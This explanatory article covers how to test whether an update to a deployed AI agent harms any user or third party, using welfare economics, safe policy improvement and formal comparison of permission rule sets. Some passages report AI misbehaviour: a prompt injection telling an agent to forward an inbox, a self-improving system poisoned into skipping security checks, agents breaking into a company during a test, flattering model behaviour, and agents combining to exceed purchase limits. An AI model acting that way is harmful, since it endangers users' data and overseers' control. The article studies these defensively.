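# How to check that an update to a deployed AI agent leaves no affected user worse off

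## What it means for an update to leave no one worse off

A deployed AI agent is an AI system in everyday use that carries out tasks for people, such as answering questions, writing code, booking appointments or switching on the lights. Its operator, the company or public body that runs it, updates it from time to time. An update is any change to the agent's model, policy or permissions. The model is the trained network that produces the agent's outputs. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed. It depends mostly on the model, but also on the operator's standing instructions and settings. The permissions are what the agent may access and do, such as which files it may open and whether it may spend money.

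An update can raise an agent's average performance and still harm some of the people it affects. Checking for such harm is difficult partly because "no one is worse off" has several meanings, and an update can satisfy one but not another.

Google's replacement of its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini, which runs on a large language model, is an everyday example of a model update. Droid Life's *Pixel Owners Vent Over Forced Switch From Google Assistant to Gemini* (2026) describes some phone owners who lost home-automation routines that the old assistant ran in seconds. Others had no trouble and used Gemini for tasks such as making a shopping list from a photo of a kitchen whiteboard. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports a reader poll by the magazine Android Authority in which about 42% called Gemini a step back, 20.9% had a mixed experience and 13% saw a clear improvement.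 The respondents were self-selected, so the percentages are a poor guide to users in general, but they do suggest that the replacement left some users better off and others worse off.

A policy can change while the model stays the same. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy by adding an instruction to the agent's system prompt (the standing text that precedes every conversation). Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

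An update can also change only an agent's permissions. For example, an e-mail assistant that could only draft replies may now send them too, while its model and instructions stay the same. Affected parties are all the people whose outcomes the update can change, whether or not they use the agent, so they include the people who receive these e-mails.

### Pareto improvement and individual rationality

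A Pareto improvement is a change that makes no one worse off and at least one party better off. A closely related condition comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people who hold private information. Individual rationality, or the participation constraint, is the condition that each party does at least as well by taking part as under its outside option, meaning whatever it would get by staying out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) puts it in plain terms: participating should make no agent worse off. With uᵢ for what party i can expect from taking part and cᵢ for the value of not participating, the notation of *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024) reduces to

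uᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every party i.

To apply this condition to an update, we treat living with the new version as "taking part" and the old version as the outside option. Then cᵢ is the utility party i got before the update, and the condition becomes uᵢ(new) ≥ uᵢ(old) for everyone. If the inequality is also strict for at least one party, the update is a Pareto improvement. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) similarly uses each member's utility under the status quo as the outside option in its participation constraint for groups that vote on a reform.

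Whether an update leaves a user worse off depends on which outside option it is compared with. Suppose the old assistant was worth 8 to a user, the new one is worth 5, and having no assistant is worth 3. The new version satisfies individual rationality relative to having no assistant, so she will keep using it, but she has still lost 3 relative to the old version. An operator that points to users who stayed has therefore shown very little about whether the update hurt them.

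The old version also changes with each update, so whether users are worse off can depend on which earlier version is used for comparison. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the changed version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) treats the general case, in which this period's outcome becomes next period's outside option, and finds it much harder to solve because it is unclear in advance which participation constraints will bind.

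### Ex ante, interim and ex post

If an outcome involves chance, one must also choose when to judge it. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency that differ partly in when people's welfare is evaluated. An ex ante judgement comes before people know their own circumstances, an interim judgement once each person knows their own, and an ex post judgement after everything is known.

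An update can make a user better off ex ante, meaning in expectation, but worse off ex post, once the outcome is known. Suppose the old version is worth 8 to her, and the new version is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. The new version's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so she gains 1 ex ante. But if she gets the worse outcome, she loses 3, so the update can't guarantee that she will be no worse off ex post.

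Whether the update leaves her worse off at the interim stage depends on what she knows about herself. If everyone faces the same 0.2 chance of the bad outcome, knowing her own circumstances doesn't change her estimate, and she still expects 9. But suppose 40% of users make unusual requests and get the bad outcome half the time, while the other 60% never get it. The overall chance is still 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the ex ante value is still 9. A user who knows her requests are unusual now expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is less than the 8 she had before the update.

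An ex post guarantee implies an interim one, and an interim guarantee implies an ex ante one, because an average of gains cannot be negative if none of the gains is negative. The reverse does not hold. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a scheme for funding public goods, by the economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that is fully efficient but violates the interim participation constraint. Some people, knowing their own circumstances, would rather stay out, so the scheme is feasible only if participation is mandatory. An update that an operator installs for every user at once is mandatory in the same way.

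*Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) links the timings to when participants may leave. Under interim individual rationality, they decide whether to take part before the auction starts, while under ex post individual rationality they may withdraw at the end. The closest software equivalent to the ex post case is a user who can try the new version, look at the result and go back to the old one without losing anything.

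Papers define "ex post" differently, so a claim of "ex post" safety needs to be checked against the definition it uses. *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter, uses an ex post condition that still averages over any random element in the mechanism. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies a recommendation system that can learn about untried options only by recommending them to someone. In its example, the default option is worth 8 and two untried options have expected values of 10 and 5. The ex ante condition lets the system choose randomly between the untried options as long as it picks the better one with a probability of at least 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The ex post condition never allows the system to recommend the option with the expected value of 5, but it does allow the other one, whose true value may be anything from 0 to 20. A user under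 this "ex post" guarantee can therefore get 0 instead of 8.

Agents that run on language models usually add randomness of their own, because they sample their outputs. The thread that Droid Life followed began with a user who had asked Gemini the same question twice and got opposite answers. A guarantee that averages over possible outputs does not cover a user who gets a bad one.

### Safe policy improvement

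Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a comparable condition for policies. Safe policy improvement means adopting a new policy only when data show, with a chosen confidence, that its expected return is no worse than the baseline's beyond a stated tolerance. The baseline is the situation with which one compares the updated agent, usually the version now deployed. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards discounted. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, write the criterion in one line, here with the symbol for the environment left out:

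P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The new policy is π and the baseline policy is π₀. ρ gives a policy's expected return in the true environment, ζ is the tolerance, and δ is the risk of error that the operator accepts. If ζ is one percentage point and δ is 0.05, the procedure must produce a new policy whose expected return is at most one point below the baseline's at least 95 times in 100.

The 95-in-100 probability is over the records of past interactions that the operator could have collected. Any such record is finite, and an unlucky one can make a bad policy look good. The probability does not measure the share of users who come out unharmed.

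Users appear in the formula only through ρ, which is a single number. For an agent that serves many people, ρ is normally the average of each group's result, weighted by that group's share of the use.

### Three groups, and three strengths of claim

Consider an assistant that serves 10,000 users in three groups, each user with the same number of tasks. An update changes the rate at which it completes those tasks:

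| Group | Users | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| B | 3,000 | 70% | 74% | +4 points |
| C | 1,000 | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| All | 10,000 | 71% | 77.2% | +6.2 points |

With enough data, this update easily meets the criterion for safe policy improvement at zero tolerance. Even if C's success rate fell from 80% to 8%, the average would still be 71%.

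An operator might make three claims about an update, each stronger than the last. The first, *better on average*, is true here. The second, *no worse for each group*, is false because C loses ten points. The third is *no worse for each individual*. If every affected party counts as an individual, this is the "no one worse off" condition of a Pareto improvement.

The three timings can be applied to the same table. Someone who does not know which group she is in sees her chance of success rise from 71% to 77.2%, an ex ante gain. Once she learns that she is in group C, she expects a loss. She finds out what happens to her own task only ex post.

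The operator could fix the group-level failure by leaving C on the old version. No group would then lose, and the average would rise to 78.2%, a point higher than with the full release. But whether any group loses depends on how users are grouped. B's four-point gain might consist of 1,500 users who go from 70% to 84% and 1,500 who go from 70% to 64%, and B's average would not show that half its users had lost.

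Individuals can lose even when their group gains overall. If each of the 6,000 members of A has one task, and the old version completes 4,200 of the tasks and the new version 4,800, the net gain is 600. That could mean that 600 people gained and nobody lost, or that 1,000 gained and 400 lost. Both cases produce the same two success rates, so the rates limit the possible number of losers but can't determine it.

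Insisting on the individual claim for every update has two drawbacks. Bahar and colleagues point out that a system held to the strictest duty towards each user always picks the option that currently looks best, and so rarely learns anything. In the model of Bouton and colleagues, one member who prefers the status quo in all circumstances can block any reform that needs unanimity. If each of the 10,000 users independently had a one in a thousand chance of being such a person, the chance that none of them was would be about 1 in 22,000.

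### By construction or by statistics

Any of these claims can be guaranteed by construction, because the update cannot change a user's service, or by statistics, because somebody measured the new version on a sample and found no loss, or none above a certain size.

The October change to GPT-6 Luna affected customers differently depending on their plan. OpenAI did not change the main model on its Plus and Pro plans, and subscribers get the changed Luna only as a fallback after they reach their message limit. Those who stay under the limit keep the same model, so no test results are needed to show that the update leaves them no worse off. For users of the free plan, the only evidence is measurements, and Infobae reports some declines. The score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on its harder variant fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On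 a companion test about mental health, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. These figures are averages over test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about any particular user.

Claude Code shows how measurement can fall short. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the agent felt less intelligent, and on 7 April the company restored the old setting. This was one of three changes that spring, each affecting a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic says that neither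 its own use nor its evaluations reproduced the reported problems at first. Customers who called the model directly through its programming interface were unaffected, because all three changes were made to Claude Code itself.

In the three-group example, leaving C on the old version guarantees by construction that the update makes none of C's members worse off, provided that the old version keeps running as before and that they do not deal with people whose assistants have changed. If they receive messages that A's assistants write, the update can still affect them.

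We would need statistical evidence to justify moving C to a repaired version. Suppose the old and repaired versions both succeed on 80% of C's tasks. In a sample of 1,000 tasks, the measured success rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a result of 78% would be unremarkable, and no sample of that size could rule out a true loss of one point. Some methods for safe policy improvement, including those of Simão and colleagues, combine unchanged behaviour with statistical evidence. They copy the baseline's behaviour where data are scarce and change it only where there are enough data to judge.

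## Deciding who is affected, what counts as worse, and compared with what

Before an operator can test whether an update leaves anyone worse off, it has to decide whose outcomes count, how to measure them and what to compare them with. Each choice can turn a pass into a failure. The operator should write these choices down before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick a combination that the update passes.

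### Who is affected

Account holders are the easiest affected parties to list because the operator already has their details, but one account can serve many people. An employer may hold the account while its staff use the agent, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model has customers the model's operator never sees. The list should also include the people the agent contacts or acts on, such as job applicants it ranks, and the people who run the websites and computer systems it uses.

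Suppose an agent books medical appointments, and an update makes it check for cancellations every minute instead of every hour. Its users get earlier appointments, but patients who phone the clinic find fewer free slots, and the company that runs the booking website has to answer sixty times as many requests from each agent. A survey of the agent's users would show the benefit but miss both of these harms.

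Agents can seriously harm people who never use them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July.

An agent can also affect people through what it makes. Anyone who runs insecure code written by an agent, for example, is an affected party. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that rewrites its own instructions. Tampered test tasks led the system to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

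One way to build the list is to go through everything the agent can do and ask whom each action affects. The operator won't be able to name all of these people, but it can describe them by role, such as "patients who book by phone", and look for evidence about each role.

### What counts as worse

Operators have several measures to choose from, and each can miss losses that another would find:

| Measure | Typical evidence | A loss it can miss |
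|---|---|---|
| Task success | The share of test tasks the agent completes | The agent completes the task but takes an hour longer |
| Stated preference | Users say which version they would rather have | Harm to people whom nobody asked |
| Ranking of outputs | Judges compare two answers without knowing which version wrote which | Problems that appear only after weeks of use |
| Cost | Money and time per completed task | Worse results at a lower price |
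| Privacy | The personal data the agent reads, keeps or passes on | A drop in the quality of its work |
| Relied-on behaviour | Whether the new version still does specific things that users depend on | The loss of a habit that nobody told the operator about |

An operator can require that an update cause no loss on any of these measures, but few updates will pass. If the operator combines the measures into one score instead, it has to decide, for example, how much loss of privacy a higher success rate justifies. People differ on that, so an update can raise the score and still leave some of them worse off in their own judgment.

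Any list of measures is also likely to be incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what can happen when an objective leaves out things that a person values. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U increases with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, so beyond some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. The agent maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

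Their main theorem concerns worlds in which, for every utility level, the feasible states that give her at least that much utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In such a world, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually lowers her utility to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

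The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the proxy among those that keep her utility at or above the chosen level. From there, the agent can slightly lower an attribute that the proxy omits, which leaves the proxy score unchanged, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy score, so the proxy's optimum must lie outside the states that keep her utility at or above that level.

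Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the omitted two at 7, that nothing can fall below 0, and that the system raises the first pair in step while lowering the second pair in step:

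| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility peaks midway and ends below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which a higher proxy does guarantee higher utility, at least for small changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

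(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the utility gained by spending a little more of the limited resources on it. The proxy must consist of the attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities at present, valued as the person values them. The agent must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only in order to raise one that the proxy counts. If U and C are also suitably smooth and curved, there is a region around the current state in which every improvement in the proxy improves her utility too.

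In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the two omitted attributes, so the guarantee holds for small changes. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the guarantee no longer holds, so the designers have to choose a new proxy or stop.

This gives an operator a reason to keep updates small and to reconsider its measures between them. It doesn't show that any particular update did harm, since a single update rarely pushes a proxy to its limit. The model also includes only one person. If the affected parties care about different things, a proxy that is safe for one of them may not be safe for another. The paper's alternative is to hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it difficult for an agent to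 leave unchanged a large set of things that nobody has listed.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users lost something that performance measures did not capture. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Most users lost access to the older model at once, and many protested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and VentureBeat reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

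Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work. One creative professional had used it as a business partner and called its removal without notice a huge blow. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion. A benchmark might detect worse creative writing, but it would be unlikely to detect the loss of a familiar companion.

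The reaction was also stronger than usual for an OpenAI release. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified posts from 20 Reddit forums and compared the periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's systems rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. On average, the negative share fell by half a point after an OpenAI release. Sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mostly because people complained less about GPT-5.

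These posts are evidence that users felt a loss, but weaker evidence of what had changed in the model. GPT-5 used a "router" that sent each request to one of several models, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI soon fixed faults in the router. Some early complaints may therefore have been about a temporary fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares generations of GPT models, reports that no earlier published study was known to have tested whether the claims behind the protest were true.

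On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it doesn't measure how much each of them lost. If the figure covers all of ChatGPT's users, it also includes people on the free plan, for whom OpenAI had not restored the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users cared enough to build their own substitutes.

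### Replika's 2023 update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had previously engaged in it now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companions.

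*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies, including two surveys about what the companions meant to users. The 101 respondents to the first felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. The 120 respondents to the second expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing a favourite app, brand or car, but less than losing a pet.

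To study the update, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the update. Much of this increase came from people posting more overall, as total posts rose from about 93 a day to 374. The average daily share of negative posts also rose, by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. The comparison with 2022 makes a seasonal explanation unlikely, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

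In two experiments, users of AI companions imagined an update and rated their reactions on a 100-point scale. In the first, with 320 participants, mourning averaged 8 when the companion stayed the same, 51 when it turned cold, and 39 when it turned cold but users could return to the original.

The second experiment, with 302 participants, is more useful for choosing a measure because it tested improvements. One group read that their companion now understood language better. Another read that it could now talk to thousands of other users at once and be in love with hundreds of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable, with average ratings of 83 and 77, so both updates would have passed a test of capability. But mourning averaged 21 in the first group and 40 in the second, compared with 14 among people whose companion had not changed. Participants were reacting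 to imagined changes, and people may react differently to real ones.

An operator cannot learn what share of its users an update left worse off by counting complaints from people who chose to post. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the 3,784 people in the Replika forums were about 0.15% of the app's 2.5 million active users. People who liked an update or hardly noticed it had little reason to write, and some of those who were hurt may have left without posting. Forum posts may also tend to be negative regardless of updates. Rahimzadeh and colleagues classified 38% of posts as negative and 20% as positive over their whole study period. Still, a single credible complaint is enough to refute a claim that an update left no individual worse off. To find out how many people were left worse off, and by how much, the operator needs to select a sample of users itself.

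### Compared with what

Suppose an agent books travel. Its operator accepted the first version when it completed 80% of bookings. The version now deployed completes 74%, and the operator expects that to fall to 65% over the next three months because airlines are about to redesign their websites. A proposed update would complete 72% over the same three months. Without an agent, a busy user would complete 60% of the bookings herself.

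| Baseline | Success rate | The update, at 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Version first accepted | 80% | Fails by 8 points |
| Version now deployed, as it performs today | 74% | Fails by 2 points |
| Version now deployed, as it would perform over the next three months | 65% | Passes by 7 points |
| No agent | 60% | Passes by 12 points |

The 65% baseline isolates the effect of the update, because the user will get 65% with the old version or 72% with the new one. The old version would not stay at 74%. But the 65% is a forecast, and the operator making it also influences whether it comes true. The operator could repair the old version to work with the new websites. If it lets the old version decay instead, almost any replacement will look like an improvement. A fair forecast should therefore assume the maintenance the operator would normally have done.

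Using today's 74% as the baseline requires no forecast, and users can check that figure against their own experience. Comparing each update with the first accepted version guards against small losses adding up over successive updates.

A baseline with no agent is usually the easiest to pass for users, but it can be the hardest for people the agent harms. If the old version sends someone five unwanted messages a week and the new one sends three, the update passes when compared with the old version but fails when compared with having no agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure gains and losses against the state of the world when the agent starts work. They also cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to penalise an agent for making the world very different from how it would have been without the agent.

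Someone has to be able to run or measure any baseline, and a version can change while keeping its name. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it overly flattering. According to Wu, from September ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. The most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024, so it does not match the later versions used in ChatGPT. An operator that wants to use an old version as a baseline should save the model along with its instructions and settings.

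### When someone gained unfairly from the old version

Any baseline that includes the old version entitles people to keep whatever they got from it. Suppose the appointment agent already checks for cancellations every minute, and an update slows it down so that patients who phone have a fair chance. The agent's users will wait longer, so the update fails the test.

One response is to adjust the baseline. If gᵢ is the part of party i's old utility that came from an unfair advantage, the condition becomes

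uᵢ(new) ≥ uᵢ(old) − gᵢ.

Say the old version was worth 8 to a user, but 2 of that came from appointments that other patients would otherwise have had. Subtracting those 2 gives her an adjusted baseline of 6. An update worth 7 to her fails against 8 but passes against 6. The same reasoning raises the other patients' baseline, because losing those appointments had already left them worse off under the old version.

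One argument for preserving what such users had is that they may have done nothing wrong, and many will have paid for the old version or organised their work around it. An operator allowed to subtract "unfair" gains could also excuse almost any loss by calling the lost benefit unfair. OpenAI counted less emotional reliance on the model as an improvement in GPT-5, while some users found the new model cold. A rule for setting gᵢ would be more credible if someone other than the operator wrote it before the update.

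One argument against preservation is that a Pareto test would let anyone who profits from a harmful agent block its repair. The patients who lost appointments never agreed to the arrangement, and the test offers them no remedy because it uses the existing situation as its baseline, whether or not that situation was just.

Gains that harm only the user are harder to judge. Users who enjoyed the flattering version of GPT-4o lost something when OpenAI withdrew it, though they may have been getting worse advice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Their protests would then be weak evidence that the removal left them worse off. But an operator could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint from a devoted user.

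Users therefore have the weakest claim to keep a benefit of the old version when it came at someone else's expense, and a stronger claim when only their own welfare is at stake. Even in the first case, people who relied on the old version in good faith have a reasonable claim to notice, and perhaps to a refund. The operator should also report them as worse off and explain why it went ahead with the update, because adjusting the baseline alone would hide their loss.

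A justified correction can also take away more than it needs to. The Italian authority's complaint about sexual content on Replika concerned minors, but Luka removed the feature for adults worldwide. With reliable age checks, Luka could have met that concern by blocking the feature for minors and keeping it for adult subscribers.

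## Comparing the old and new permissions

An agent acts on the world through tool calls. Each call names a tool and supplies its arguments, as in send_email(to, body). An operator can therefore write an agent's permissions as a set of rules for which calls to allow. "Rule set" is a clearer term for this than "policy", the term security researchers use, because "policy" can also mean how an agent chooses its actions.

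Suppose an office assistant has three tools, and an update changes the rules for each:

| Tool | Old rules allow | New rules allow | New set compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Creating and deleting events | Creating events | Smaller |
| E-mail | Sending to colleagues | Sending to anyone | Larger |
| Payment | Up to $100 to saved payees | Up to $50 to anyone | Neither contains the other |

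The payment rules complicate the comparison. The agent can now pay $30 to a new shop, but it can no longer pay $80 to a landlord on the saved list. Because each version allows calls that the other blocks, neither rule set as a whole contains the other.

Testing a sample of calls could easily miss the landlord. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver covers all calls at once. It takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet them or proves that none exist. To check whether the new set lies inside the old one, we have the solver search for a call that the new rules allow and the old rules block. For payments, the new rules allow any amount up to $50, and the old rules block any payment that is over $100 or goes to a payee who is not on the saved list. Paying $30 to a new shop meets both conditions, so the new set is not inside the old one.

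If the update had only lowered the limit for saved payees to $50, the solver would have to find an amount that is both at most $50 and above $100. No such amount exists, which would prove that the update adds no payments. The same check with the two rule sets swapped finds the calls that the update removes.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to protect agents from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted recipients. The rule also determines whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message so that the agent tries something else.

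When the agent calls a tool, Progent first checks the forbid rules for that tool and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise, it allows the call if an allow rule matches and blocks it if none does. No language model takes part in this decision, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

A language model does write the rules, though. It drafts a first set from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an e-mail:

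1. The first rules allow only a search for that e-mail.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent e-mails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes to allow reading e-mails and posting on Slack. This adds calls, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts to that name only. Progent applies this change automatically.
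4. One of the e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing to allow outgoing e-mail, the solver detects the added calls and the approver can refuse.

With A(P) for the set of all calls that rule set P allows, the solver checks for each proposed set P′, one tool at a time, whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If this holds, the change is a narrowing. If it doesn't, the change is an expansion, even if it also removes calls, as the new payment rules do. Between approvals, the allowed sets therefore form a chain:

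A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of calls the agent can make never grows without approval. Progent applies it to changes within a task, but an operator could hold its own updates to the same rule. After any number of unapproved updates, the agent could then make only calls that the last approved version could make. However, this check doesn't prevent an update from removing useful calls, and a rule set that blocks everything would pass.

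Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an undefended agent and 1.0% of the time against one using Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent's success on legitimate tasks stayed about the same.

In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The results are therefore good evidence for the rules the model wrote, but they don't test the approval step. On AgentDojo, the first rule set cut the attack rate to 2.5% with no later changes. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so this reviewer would have had few later decisions to make. An operator's updates may well add powers more often, since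 adding powers is a common reason to release an update.

### Margrave and Cedar

Progent's check detects only added calls. Margrave, an older tool for rules about access to data, detects both added and removed permissions. It compares two versions of a rule set and finds every request whose outcome changes, along with the old and new outcomes. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) describe this method, which they call change-impact analysis, in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*.

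In one example, someone adds teaching assistants to a university's rules for grades but carelessly gives them the same rights as the faculty. Margrave finds eight kinds of request that the new rules permit and the old ones did not. Four of them involve students' official grades, which assistants should not be able to access. An administrator could spot the mistake from this list without having written a rule that forbids it.

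By design, Margrave treats neither newly permitted nor newly denied requests as worse. Fisler and colleagues note that a newly permitted request is often dangerous, but that a newly denied one should also cause concern when the purpose of a change is to publish information. This suits an operator looking for anyone an update might harm.

Newer tools of this kind exist for Cedar, a language for permission rules developed by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an AWS program that compares two rule sets for each action and reports whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. AWS has proved that its translation of the rules into the solver's formulas is correct, so a result of "equivalent" holds for every possible request, not only the tested ones.

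*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for building such analyses. When a rule set lacks the property being checked, the analysis returns a counterexample with a specific user, action and resource. On eight example applications, each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three of the applications. At that speed, an operator can run a comparison before every update.

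In December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a checkpoint that applies Cedar rules to AI agents' tool calls. AWS made it generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows why such rules need a formal comparison. In its example, a retailer's agent may give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An update adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows more discounts, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. An order of 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets the discount. The formal comparison reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the update did not change.

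### What the comparison proves

Comparing the old and new rules proves which calls became possible or impossible, provided that every call passes through the checkpoint that enforces the rules. It does not show what those calls do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same. The old and new rule sets would then be equivalent, even though the agent now discloses more.

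The enforcement can also be looser than the written rules. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. If the system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail, the mail service cannot enforce the user's limits. The operator therefore needs to compare what the old and new systems enforce, as well as their written rules.

Comparing permissions can also miss breaches of limits on totals. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item hands the job to two others, each of which may also buy one. Each keeps to its limit, but together they can buy two. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Cedar is a poor fit for rules that depend on what the agent did earlier because it is stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory from one request to the next. A $50 limit per payment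 does not stop an agent from paying $50 ten times unless something else tracks the total.

The comparison also doesn't show which permitted calls the agent will make. If the old model never used its payment tool and the new one uses it every week, users could end up much better or worse off even though the permissions are identical.

### From permissions to welfare

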